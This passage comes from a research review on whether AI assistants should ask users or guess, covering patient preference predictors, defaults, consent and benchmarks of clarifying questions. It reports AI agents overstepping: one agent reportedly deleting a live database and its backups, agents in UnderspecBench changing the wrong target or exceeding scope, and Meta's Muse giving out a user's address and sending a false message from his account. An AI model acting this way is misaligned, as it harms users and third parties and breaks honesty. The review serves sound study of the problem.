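5. Nothing about using a predictor is bad enough to outweigh this gain.

A very crude rule gave early support to the claim about accuracy. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule used no information about the individual patient, but it was right in 78.5% of cases. Surrogates who had known the patient for decades were right in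 78.4% of the same scenarios.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) describes the first machine-learning predictor of patient preferences, built with data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of ageing. It predicted whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Versions using demographic facts, information likely to be in health records, or richer personal information all predicted this more accurately than the participants' own partners. The best version was 70.6% accurate, about the same as surrogates in other studies.

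### A predictor for one person

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed fine-tuning a language model on material such as the patient's emails, social media posts, health records and questionnaire answers. Relatives could then question this "digital psychological twin", which would also estimate how strongly the patient felt and how much they would want their family involved.

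*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), a reply to critics, argues that a predictor with "something like 85% accuracy" would far outperform most relatives. The researchers had not yet finished and tested a prototype, and took the figure from Park and colleagues' interview experiment, where it measures the model's accuracy relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. The model's plain accuracy from interviews was about 69%, close to the 68% for surrogates, although the questions were different.

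Such predictions may also not be very personal. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) separated each survey answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. In four public datasets, predicting the average for everyone beat language models that had a description of the person, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In the dataset where participants answered twice, 61% of the variation in deviations was stable, so the models did not fall short because deviations were random. Most of the stable variation came from tastes specific to one question, like wanting a stronger policy on one issue but not on others. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific variation, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

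Critics warned that a personalised predictor might default to the most common opinion in its training data. Earp and colleagues replied that better fine-tuning could probably fix this. In Ahn and colleagues' tests, both fine-tuned models captured less of what was specific to the person than they had before fine-tuning. But the models' developers had trained them on many people's survey answers, and a model trained on one patient's letters might do better.

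*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) raises a related dilemma. If a patient's emails contain good evidence of what she would want, her family can read them and get more context than a model's summary would give. If they contain none, the model has little to go on. Earp and colleagues imagine a predictor citing a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. A search tool that found the email would be just as useful. The dilemma is less convincing when the evidence consists of hundreds of weak clues that no relative could combine, but nobody has shown that a model can combine them well enough.

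### Statistics about other people

Even an accurate predictor might rely on the wrong kind of evidence. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compares this problem to a puzzle from law. A blue bus hits Jane's car. The Blue Bus Company runs 99% of the blue buses in town, but a fairly reliable witness says this one belonged to its competitor. If the witness is right 80% of the time, the odds that the bus was the Blue Bus Company's are still 99 × 0.2 to 1 × 0.8, or about 25 to 1. Civil courts normally require only that a claim be more likely than not, but most American courts would not find against the company without evidence linking it to this particular accident.

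Sharadin then imagines a patient whose advance directive refuses palliative care. The hospital gives it to him anyway, because 99.94% of people like him prefer it. Nobody proposes overriding directives this way, and most people feel that the patient has a complaint. But it is hard to say what the complaint is if he only wanted his treatment to match his preferences. People sometimes misreport what they want, and if this happens one time in 100, the odds are about 17 to 1 that the directive is a mistake and he does prefer palliative care.

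However, the two figures can't both be right if the hospital's statistic comes from asking people. If only 6 people in 10,000 say they would refuse, the rate of mistaken refusals can be at most about 6 in 10,000, not 1 in 100. A refusal is therefore far better evidence than the first calculation suggests. A person's own statement should normally outweigh even an extreme statistic about similar people.

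Sharadin offers two explanations for the unease that remains. One is that relying on statistics violates people's autonomy by treating their choices as if their group had determined them. The other is that relying on statistics only sounds as if it treats people this way. Suppose a guest brings wine because his host listens to public radio, and public radio listeners tend to prefer wine to ale. He need not believe that the radio gave her the taste. She may be offended if he says "I know you listen to public radio", but less so if he adds that he was trying to bring something she would like. Sharadin leans towards this second explanation and concludes only that anyone who objects to bare statistics in court should object to them in hospital too.

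The two settings still differ, because a verdict makes a company pay for something it may not have done, whereas a prediction is supposed to benefit the patient. If nobody knows anything else about her, ignoring the statistics would make her more likely to get a treatment she would have refused. But Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, notes that designers must decide which facts to include and how to weigh them, and that several reasonable models may be possible.

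### Respect for the patient's reasons

The philosopher Stephen John objects that respecting someone takes more than reaching the decision they would have reached. Earp and colleagues describe a strong version of his view, in which those who decide for a patient should use only the reasons, values and evidence that the patient would have used. For example, a religious patient may be happy for a program to consider her faith but appalled that it considered her insurance.

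A defender of prediction can reply that the program uses her insurance as evidence of what she wants, not as a reason to treat her differently. Earp and colleagues add that John's standard is stricter than the one we apply to relatives. If a son reports that his father refused ventilation last month, the doctors take this into account even if the son never learned why. Many people can't explain their own treatment preferences either.

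A patient may still object to how others find out what she wants. She might accept a prediction based on a questionnaire but not one based on her old social media posts. Earp and colleagues would let people decline the predictor or exclude some of their data. This seems a good reply, but it requires asking people in advance.

The replies also depend on what the predictor is meant to predict. Earp and colleagues agree with one of their critics that it should identify the treatment that best fits the patient's values, even if she would have chosen differently. They don't want doctors to withhold a drip because a patient's terror of needles would have made her refuse it. But this aim weakens the claim that the predictor merely reports the patient's choice. It also makes errors harder to detect, because researchers test predictors against the choices people say they would make. An assistant that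 reasoned like this about someone awake would be deciding what they "really" want, which OpenAI's Model Spec warns against.

### Being asked

Some people care about who decides as well as what happens, but evidence from medicine suggests that fewer do than one might expect. Earp and colleagues report that only 21.8% of people still give priority to their family's involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what a patient wants. In a survey of patients by Wendler and colleagues (2016), nearly 80% wanted doctors or relatives to use a predictor of patients' preferences if it made decisions more accurate, though most of these wanted their family to receive the prediction without being bound by it.

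These answers are about what should happen when the patient can't take part, so they don't show that people who could decide for themselves would accept a correct prediction instead. A surgeon who operated on a conscious, competent patient without consent would wrong him even if the patient had been about to agree, because correctly predicting consent doesn't give the surgeon permission to operate.

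Most users of an assistant, like the patient in the doctor's office, can be asked what they want. The argument for a predictor relies on the claim that somebody has to guess, and it compares the predictor with relatives, who are wrong about a third of the time. An assistant can usually ask the user, so its guess should be compared with the user's own answer. Predicting as well as a spouse does is not a good enough reason to guess when the user is there to answer.

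The medical argument applies more closely when a user is unreachable and waiting would hurt them. If someone starts emptying a user's bank account while she is on a plane, and the bank offers to freeze her card, an agent with access to the account should probably accept. This is because it can't ask her, nearly everyone would agree to the freeze, and she can unfreeze the card when she lands.

### The case for leaving people alone

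Asking can also show too little respect. In "Choosing Not to Choose" (2014), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that people often want somebody else to decide, because they are busy or know they lack the information. He argues that an institution that makes them choose anyway, supposedly for their own good, is being paternalistic because it overrides what they want. A user who says "you pick the restaurant" has made a decision, and an assistant that responds with four questions about cuisine is ignoring it.

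Sunstein compares the burden of deciding with the harm from mistakes, and adds that choosing can help people learn and develop tastes of their own. He doesn't conclude that people should always get a default. He also asked people about "predictive shopping", in which a seller sends them things it expects them to want and charges them. Most preferred to choose for themselves, though a minority liked the idea.

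"Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions" (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) examines when requiring people to choose serves them better than a default. A large American company had required new employees to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join its pension savings plan. It then switched to a telephone system under which anyone who did nothing stayed out. Three months after starting work, 69% of employees hired under the first system had joined, compared with 41% under the second. The second group took about 30 months to reach the pattern of saving that the first had reached in three. The move from paper to telephone may explain part of the gap, but such a large difference suggests that many people who stayed out had not got round to joining.

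In the paper's model, a worker whose ideal savings rate is s loses κ(s − d)² in every period spent at the default rate d, where κ sets how much a mismatch matters. Changing the rate takes effort, which varies from day to day. Workers also give extra weight to the present, so they put off changes they would be better off making now.

Suppose an unsuitable setting loses a user 1 point a week, and changing it takes 10 points of effort. The user counts anything after today at half its value, so changing the setting today feels like a loss of 10, and changing it next week feels like a loss of (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5. She therefore waits. She reasons the same way every week and loses 52 points in a year. The table gives the total loss for 100 users over a year.

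| Users whom the default doesn't suit | Default, users procrastinate | Default, users act at once | Everyone has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 260 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 2,600 | 500 | 1,000 |

Requiring a choice is better than setting a default only if people procrastinate and the default is wrong for more than about 19% of them. Carroll and colleagues similarly find that a required choice works best when people tend to procrastinate and want very different things, while a default works better when they want similar things or don't understand the decision well enough to make it.

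An assistant's saved settings resemble the pension plan. A user may never get round to changing how long the assistant keeps her conversations, so if people differ on this, it makes sense to ask her once, when she starts using it. There is less need to ask about the tone of a draft email, because she can see the draft and will probably object to a wrong tone before sending it.

### Choices that need an answer whatever the odds

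The usual rule can cover choices that belong to the user if it adds a loss, W, for acting without the user's say, whether or not the guess is right. If p is the probability that the guess is right, L is the loss from a wrong guess and c is the loss from asking, then acting without asking has an expected loss of (1 − p)L + W. The assistant should ask if this exceeds c. As p approaches 1, the first term approaches 0 but W remains, so if W is greater than c, the assistant should ask however confident it is.

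For the choice between an aisle and a window seat, W is almost zero. It is larger when the act's value or force depends partly on the user having made the decision. The clearest example is consent to surgery, to a contract or to the use of one's photograph. Commitments made in the user's name are similar. When an assistant accepts an invitation or apologises to a colleague, the other person assumes the user decided to do so. If she didn't, the assistant has misled that person, and she must either keep a promise she didn't make or take it back.

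A correct guess is also not enough when an assistant shares personal facts. Suppose a user is pregnant and plans to tell her manager on Friday. If the assistant mentions the pregnancy to him on Tuesday while rearranging a work trip, it has guessed correctly that she was willing to tell him. But it has taken away her chance to decide when and how he found out, and it can't undo the disclosure. The assistant could have moved the trip without giving a reason.

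An assistant need not ask about every consent or commitment. Confirming that a user will attend her regular team meeting is a commitment, but W is tiny, and asking every week would be a nuisance. Some philosophers would reject the formula because it treats the user's authority as one more loss to weigh against the others. Their view and the formula lead to the same action when asking is easy. When asking is very hard, as with the user on the plane, the formula allows an agent to act without asking, but a strict rule might not.

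### Permission given in advance

A user can answer many such questions at once by giving a standing permission, such as "You can give my passport number to any airline I book with." When the assistant later fills in an airline's form, it is carrying out her decision, so W is close to zero. It still has to judge whether the permission covers the case. If setting up the permission takes three points of effort and answering each separate question takes one, the permission saves her effort from the fourth booking onwards.

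People could grant such permissions without writing them from scratch. In the medical debate, Earp and colleagues describe a proposal to have a predictor fill in a draft advance directive while the person can still read and correct it. An assistant could likewise notice that a user has approved the last five invitations from her team and offer to accept future ones automatically. Her approvals are a good reason to make the offer, but they don't count as permission, particularly since people who see many prompts tend to approve them without much thought.

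Permissions should also be narrow and easy to withdraw, because people change their minds. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026), about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences in ways that are hard to predict. Permission to pay the electricity bill shouldn't cover a bill for ten times the usual amount, and permission given two years ago may need renewing before the assistant relies on it for something serious. For some decisions, advance permission doesn't work at all. A user can hardly agree in advance to whatever contract a future employer may offer, because she doesn't yet know its terms. She also can't permit her assistant to pass on a secret that a friend has told her.

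## What current models do when a request is incomplete

To follow the rule for when to ask, an assistant has to notice that something is missing, ask a useful question, and take more care when a mistake would do more harm. A model can be good at one of these and bad at another. The finished work doesn't show whether the assistant missed the gap or noticed it and guessed, so the most informative tests measure these skills separately.

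### Answering ambiguous questions

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, of which 575 had more than one reasonable reading. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. In one test, the models judged whether each question was ambiguous, and most recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. In a separate test, they were given the same questions to answer, and they almost always did so without asking for clarification. The Claude models asked most often, in up to about 5% of ambiguous cases.

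The gap between noticing ambiguity and asking about it is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, and a model that labelled a random 70% of all questions ambiguous would "recognise" 70% of the ambiguous ones. Naming all three actresses would also count as answering rather than asking, although it may be the best response to a question about Annie.

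Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages raised their average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55% but made them ask clarifying questions even less often. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages act as a sign that the question is answerable. An assistant that searches the web before replying may therefore find a good answer to one reading of a question and overlook the others.

All ten models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have since been replaced. Some newer models ask more. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models as web-browsing agents, with a language model playing 44 different users who put requests in their own words. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. None of the other seven, which included Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, asked in more than 5%. Web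 tasks differ too much from one-line questions for these figures to measure progress since the older models.

### When people ask

People often guess too. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations from a building task in Minecraft. One person, the architect, could see the target structure and told another, the builder, where to put the blocks. When the architect used an ambiguous phrase such as "the previous one", builders almost always picked a reading and placed the blocks, sometimes adding "like that?". They found only one case in which a later clarifying question came close to being about an ambiguous phrase.

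Builders asked about the task itself. In 77% of the conversations, they or the architect asked at least one clarifying question, such as "Are we repeating the pattern with orange and yellow?" The models in the study, which included Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, asked more than people did about ambiguous words and less about the task. Reasoning step by step seemed to make the models' questions more frequent and more relevant.

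The builders' habit mostly fits the decision rule. A misplaced block takes seconds to remove, and the architect is watching, whereas asking about the overall pattern can save a dozen instructions. But one builder, told to do "the same thing on the other side," guessed what that meant and had to redo a lot of work. Given the same conversation, a model first asked which way to mirror the blocks.

### Coding tasks with details removed

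*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents doing software work notice that a request is incomplete, ask about it and use the answers. GPT-4o shortened 500 descriptions of real problems in open-source programs, leaving out details such as error messages and code. The agents could ask questions of a simulated user who had the complete description.

Agents solved up to 74% more problems when the researchers required them to ask questions than when they had only the shortened descriptions and could not ask. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with complete descriptions, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its own.

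In another test, agents received either a complete or a shortened description and could choose whether to ask questions. The researchers told them either that they could ask if anything was unclear or that asking was critical to success. An ideal agent would ask about every shortened description and none of the complete ones.

| Model | May ask: shortened | May ask: complete | Asking critical: shortened | Asking critical: complete |
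|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama asked questions but could not tell when they were needed. Qwen 3 Coder never asked in this test, although it was about as good at programming as Sonnet 4. The stronger instruction made Sonnet 4 ask about more of the shortened descriptions but no more of the complete ones, so it could probably detect many of the gaps it had not asked about before. However, these gaps were easy to detect. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that real incomplete reports contain more technical detail than the shortened ones and so look more like complete reports.

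Agents also differed in how well they used what the user told them. When the researchers made it ask questions, Qwen 3 Coder asked an average of six, while Sonnet 4 learned nearly as much from four. Sonnet explored the code first and then asked about what it could not find there. Qwen sometimes asked which files to change and then searched for them anyway, which wasted the user's answer.

### What questions achieve on long tasks

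*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 285 incomplete tasks, made by deleting one or two pieces of information from longer jobs. The researchers first ran agents on the incomplete tasks to see which deletions mattered, then gave agents a tool for asking questions of a simulated user who knew the missing details. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded without and with this tool. The office-style tool tasks required agents to combine several online services, and the code repairs came from real software projects.

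| Model | Tool tasks: asked in | Tool tasks: success | Code repairs: asked in | Code repairs: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% of attempts | 42% → 74% | 81% of attempts | 69% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% → 78% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% → 72% | 12% | 69% → 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

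How often a model asked depended heavily on the kind of work. Sonnet 4.5 asked in most of the tool tasks but hardly ever in code repairs. Without help, it repaired more of the incomplete code tasks than any other model, so it may have had less need to ask. But GPT-5.2 overtook it by asking questions, which suggests that Sonnet 4.5 would have benefited from asking more.

On the tool tasks, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points from the user's answers, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. Pu and colleagues report a gain per question of 0.07 points for GPT-5.2 and 0.17 for Sonnet 4.5. This measure is useful for comparing models that gain about the same amount. Otherwise it can make a model that rarely asks look better than it is. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest value in the study, 0.24, on a third group of tasks set in a simulated company, but it asked in 18% of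 attempts and gained only 4.8 points. If a question takes the user ten seconds and a failed task takes an hour to repair, GPT-5.2's extra questions could easily be worth asking whenever they prevent even a few more failures.

How a detail is left out also matters. In tests with Gemini 3 Flash, replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could be especially harmful, because agents then often made a confident wrong assumption. They had a better chance of noticing the gap when the detail was deleted altogether. This is a problem for ordinary requests, which are full of phrases like "the report" and "the usual place".

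### Whether the questions find out what the user wants

An agent can ask plenty of questions and still not learn what the user wants. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) separated working out the task from carrying it out. A simulated user who had a toy excavator in mind, for example, began with a request like "I need something to keep him busy". The model could converse with the user for up to 15 turns, then had to rank 15 similar products, including the right one. The researchers did the same with office work and command-line tasks.

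On the vaguest requests, 14 models put the right option first an average of 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for office work and 32% for command-line jobs, compared with 7% for picking at random. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with reasoning switched off or set as low as possible, so they might do better with more reasoning. GPT-5.4 typically stopped asking questions within about two turns, whatever the subject. Longer conversations did not guarantee success. Qwen3.5 9B's conversations lasted six to nine turns, but it found the right product only 16% of the time.

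When 50 people each took the assistant's place in one shopping conversation, they chose the right product 48% of the time. The paper's abstract gives this figure alongside the models' 22% to 32%, but the people received more concrete first requests and the test covered only five products. On those five products, the median model was right about 25% of the time and the best model, GLM-5.1, was right 36.9% of the time. The standard errors are six and seven points, so people's lead over GLM-5.1 could be due to chance. People did better than the models on some products, such as the antacid, which they found 67% of the time while no model exceeded 39%. But most models found the right dog treats in at least 84% of attempts, compared with 67% for people.

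When the models were instead given transcripts of the conversations people had held, the median model's accuracy rose from about 25% to 49.5%, and eight of the 14 guessed better than the people who had asked the questions. So the models could work out what a user wanted from a good conversation, but were bad at holding one. A lack of knowledge about shopping was not the problem, because all 14 scored between 81% and 88% on a test of shopping tasks with complete instructions.

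Models also often asked about the wrong things in PersonaCUABench. The nine models asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24% concerned something the user had left out. When Li and colleagues forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, the share of requirements it met fell from 43.4% to 42.1%. On tasks such as ordering food or sending an email, where the agent already had the complete original instruction, the forced question lowered the share from 58.3% to 47.2%. The simulated user had answered with conditions that were not in the instruction. Real users may also add conditions when a question makes them form a new preference.

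Asking better questions would fix only some of the failures in that test. Li and colleagues looked at 1,230 runs in which a model scored worse than it had with the complete instruction. In 59.9% of them, the agent attempted something the user had asked for but got it wrong. In 17.1%, it lost points only on requirements the user never mentioned. That share was 22.9% for simulated older users and 6.2% for simulated experts, so the people who would gain most from a good question may be those who know least about the task. Another 11.2% were not real failures, because the user had asked to review the work before the last step and the agent stopped as requested.

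### Guessing when a mistake can do damage

In 2026, an agent working on a test system at the company PocketOS reportedly deleted the real database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on it. Ji, Zhang and colleagues built UnderspecBench to study such mistakes (*Coding Agents Are Guessing*, 2026). Its 69 kinds of task come from DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. They include deleting old branches of code, undoing a release and silencing an alert, and each draws on a documented incident, security flaw or property of a tool.

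For each task, the researchers kept the computer system and the correct action the same and varied only the instruction.

- Four levels of how clearly it said what to do.
- Four levels of how clearly it said what to do it to, from an exact name to phrases like "the old one" that several things could match.
- Two levels of how much damage a mistake could do, from a contained test system to a shared live one.

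This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. The agents worked in sealed test environments with confirmation prompts switched off. A program compared the system before and after each run. A run counted as a safe success if the agent made the intended change to the right target and did nothing broader than necessary.

The study covered five combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and the user. Two of the three models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, are small, so the results may not hold for the strongest models.

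| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Wrong target or too broad | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

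When agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or exceeded the scope in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the combination. (The paper's abstract gives these as shares of all runs, but its results show that they cover only the runs in which agents acted.) DeepSeek V4 acted in nearly every run, so it had both the most safe successes and the most violations. A test that counted only completed tasks would have ranked it first.

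Vague targets did the most harm. When agents acted, they succeeded safely in 67.9% of runs if the instruction named the target exactly, but in only 8.6% if the target was described most vaguely. The share of those runs that hit a wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Agents still acted in about 60% of runs with the vaguest targets, down from about 70% with clear targets. In 100 runs with the vaguest targets, they therefore made the right change about five times and caused trouble about 55 times.

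The models acted almost as often when a mistake could spread through a live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). In the flight example, making a mistake more harmful raised the confidence needed to book without asking from 67% to 97.5%. An agent that followed the rule would have acted much less often on the live systems, unless it was already almost certain about the target.

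Agents exceeded the scope most often on the two groups of tasks that involved running services, in 59.8% and 77.2% of runs, compared with at most 37.6% on any other group. Changing a traffic rule or an alert can affect many more things than deleting a branch, which affects only that branch.

Ji and colleagues accept only one correct action per task, so an agent may occasionally have lost credit for a defensible action. Production systems also often have a person approve each command, but this protection is weaker than it looks, since few of Anthropic's paid testers refused an obviously dangerous command.

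### What prompts an agent to ask

In UnderspecBench, agents asked more when the target was unclear, but other changes had less consistent effects. An agent that weighed the stakes would ask more when a mistake could do more damage. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 47.1% of runs with high potential damage, compared with 42.0% of runs with low. Its rate of asking rose from 30% to 63% as the instruction became less clear about what to do, then fell to 50% at the vaguest level.

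Ji and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that agents ask when they can identify what information is missing. An agent that finds three old branches can easily ask which one the user means. When an instruction is vague, the agent has no list of options to ask about. When it is warned that the system is live, it learns of a danger but not of a specific missing fact. As a result, agents don't always ask about the information that matters most.

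Models are especially likely to miss rules that the user forgets to mention. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, on 48 tasks in each of four harnesses. When the instruction left out the goal, agents completed only 13.8% of tasks. When it left out a rule, such as which files the agent must not open, they completed 77.5%, about the same as with complete instructions. But they followed the missing rule in only 4.7% of runs, and no run both completed the task and followed the rule.

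An agent that is about to open a file of passwords could suspect that a rule exists and check, even if nobody has mentioned one. To estimate how much asking would help, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with the same agent's result on the complete instructions. Success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when a rule was missing. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions, so they must have asked in roughly 30% of runs without a goal and 4% of runs without a rule. A missing goal stops the work, which forces the agent to notice it, but an agent can keep working without noticing that a rule is missing.

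The harness also affects whether an agent asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode (31.8% against 10.5%). In OpenCode, the model more often stopped after producing a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as a tool, though they did not test this. In AM-Bench, agents in a harness called NullClaw asked in an average of 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses.

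Asking more questions did not make Codex-5.1-mini safer. It acted on the wrong target or exceeded the scope in about 32% of runs in both harnesses, and it had fewer safe successes in Codex. It seems to have asked when it would have got the task right anyway, and guessed in many cases where it was about to make a mistake. A developer who only makes a model ask more often could get the same result.

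Models adjust how often they ask questions when told how much of a burden the questions would be. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer, or that the user was very busy and it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. For the attentive user, it asked 266 questions in 300 attempts, and the answers raised its average progress on the tasks by 25.6 points. With no such note, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. For the busy user, it asked 124 and gained 16.7. The increase from 124 questions to 186 therefore added about 6.6 points, while the next 80 questions added only 2.3. Sonnet 4.5 apparently asked some of its least useful questions only when the user had time for them.

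The note told Sonnet 4.5 when to interrupt, while the prompts in UnderspecBench described a live system and left the agent to infer that it should be more careful. The two studies used different models and tasks, but together they suggest that following an instruction about when to ask is easier for a model than judging the stakes itself. It would probably help to tell an agent with access to a live system which actions it must check first.

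### The stranger at the door

Consumer agents now face similar decisions. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's new agent Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse accepted an offer, agreed to a pickup and gave out Robb's address. Within a day, a buyer Robb knew nothing about turned up outside his home late at night, and Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was not there.

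Robb had asked Muse to sell the keyboard, so accepting a reasonable offer was arguably part of the job. Giving out his address was different, because he might have wanted to choose who got it and when. The message was worse than a poor guess about his preferences, because it contained a false statement that Muse could have checked with him. One question, such as "Can the buyer collect it from your home tonight?", would have settled the address, the time and whether Robb would be in.

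Robb and the buyer later made amends, and Meta contacted him about what had gone wrong. His experience shows that an agent can act on an unstated preference even when almost everyone would want to be consulted and the question would take only a few seconds to answer. It is only one case, so it doesn't show how often Muse makes such mistakes.

### How often agents and users interrupt each other

Most of these tests used simulated users, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers real use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Across 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to figures from the study quoted by the software company Cosmic. A turn is the work Claude does between one user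 message and the next.

When Claude stopped, it was often for reasons other than an incomplete request.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get test results or other diagnostic information | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
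| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they wanted | 5% |

These figures look much better than UnderspecBench's, but the users here were at their computers and had chosen to work with the agent interactively. A product feature that makes Claude present a plan first may also have prompted some of the stops. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments and ask unnecessary questions. Claude itself also sorted the reasons into categories.

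New users let Claude run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. The most experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. As they gained experience, users seem to have moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in, which gives Claude more freedom to guess.

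In the largest group of interruptions, users supplied context or a correction, and Claude probably should have asked first in many of these cases. Users can interrupt only when they see something going wrong, so the data can't be used to measure how often Claude guessed wrong without anyone noticing, or guessed right and saved the user a question.

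## Training a model to ask when it should

Many models can ask useful questions when told to but guess by default, probably in part because of how developers train them.

### Why ordinary post-training discourages questions

In post-training, raters usually compare single replies. Suppose a user asks for a hotel near the conference. One reply recommends a hotel that would suit 60% of users. The other asks about the budget, and the user's answer would let the model make a recommendation that suits 95% of users in its next reply. A rater who sees only the first replies is comparing a recommendation that may be good with no recommendation. A reward model trained on such choices will tend to give questions low scores, so the assistant learns to avoid asking them.

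Herlihy, Neville and colleagues made this argument in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024), adding that raters may favour long replies that cover every possibility because raters don't have to use the replies themselves. They had a language model classify 600 queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and it classified about 24% as leaving out something important. GPT-4 still answered such queries directly more often than it did anything else. In a simulated film-recommendation task, asking first gave the user nothing in the first reply but led to better recommendations in the second, especially when the request was vague. This suggests that answering at once can be a bad habit, but the researchers did not compare different kinds of training, so their results don't show where the habit comes from.

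### Scoring what happens after the question

The obvious remedy is to judge a clarifying question by the reply it leads to. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) did this for users' short factual questions in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*.

1. Collect the different answers that people expect to the same request. Each stands for one reading of it.
2. Have the model write several clarifying questions and one direct answer.
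3. For each clarifying question, have a second model play a user with each reading in turn and respond.
4. Have the assistant give each of these users a final answer.
5. Score each question or direct answer by the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. If a question ties with the direct answer, the direct answer wins.
6. Train the model to prefer the candidates with higher scores.

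Suppose two simulated users ask when the Giants last won the championship. One means the New York football team and the other means the San Francisco baseball team.

| First reply | Football fan's final answer | Baseball fan's final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The football team's year | Right | Wrong | 0.5 |
| "Do you mean the football or the baseball team?" | Right | Right | 1 |
| "Do you want the exact date?" | Right | Wrong | 0.5, loses the tie |

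If the model can't give the baseball team's record, the good question also scores 0.5, which is lower than the direct answer's score. This is sensible because asking would waste the user's time.

Only the tie-break accounts for the user's time, so a question that helps even slightly is preferred to a direct answer. The experiments also used one simulated user for each distinct answer, which gives a rare interpretation as much weight as a common one. If 99 people in 100 meant the football team, the direct answer would still score only 0.5.

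Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,960 questions with three small models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. They measured F1, which penalises both missing and wrong answers. When the models always asked a question first, they scored 32.8, 36.5 and 33.9 out of 100. They scored 28.3, 30.9 and 29.5 when an ordinary reward model, trained on single replies, had judged the questions in training instead.

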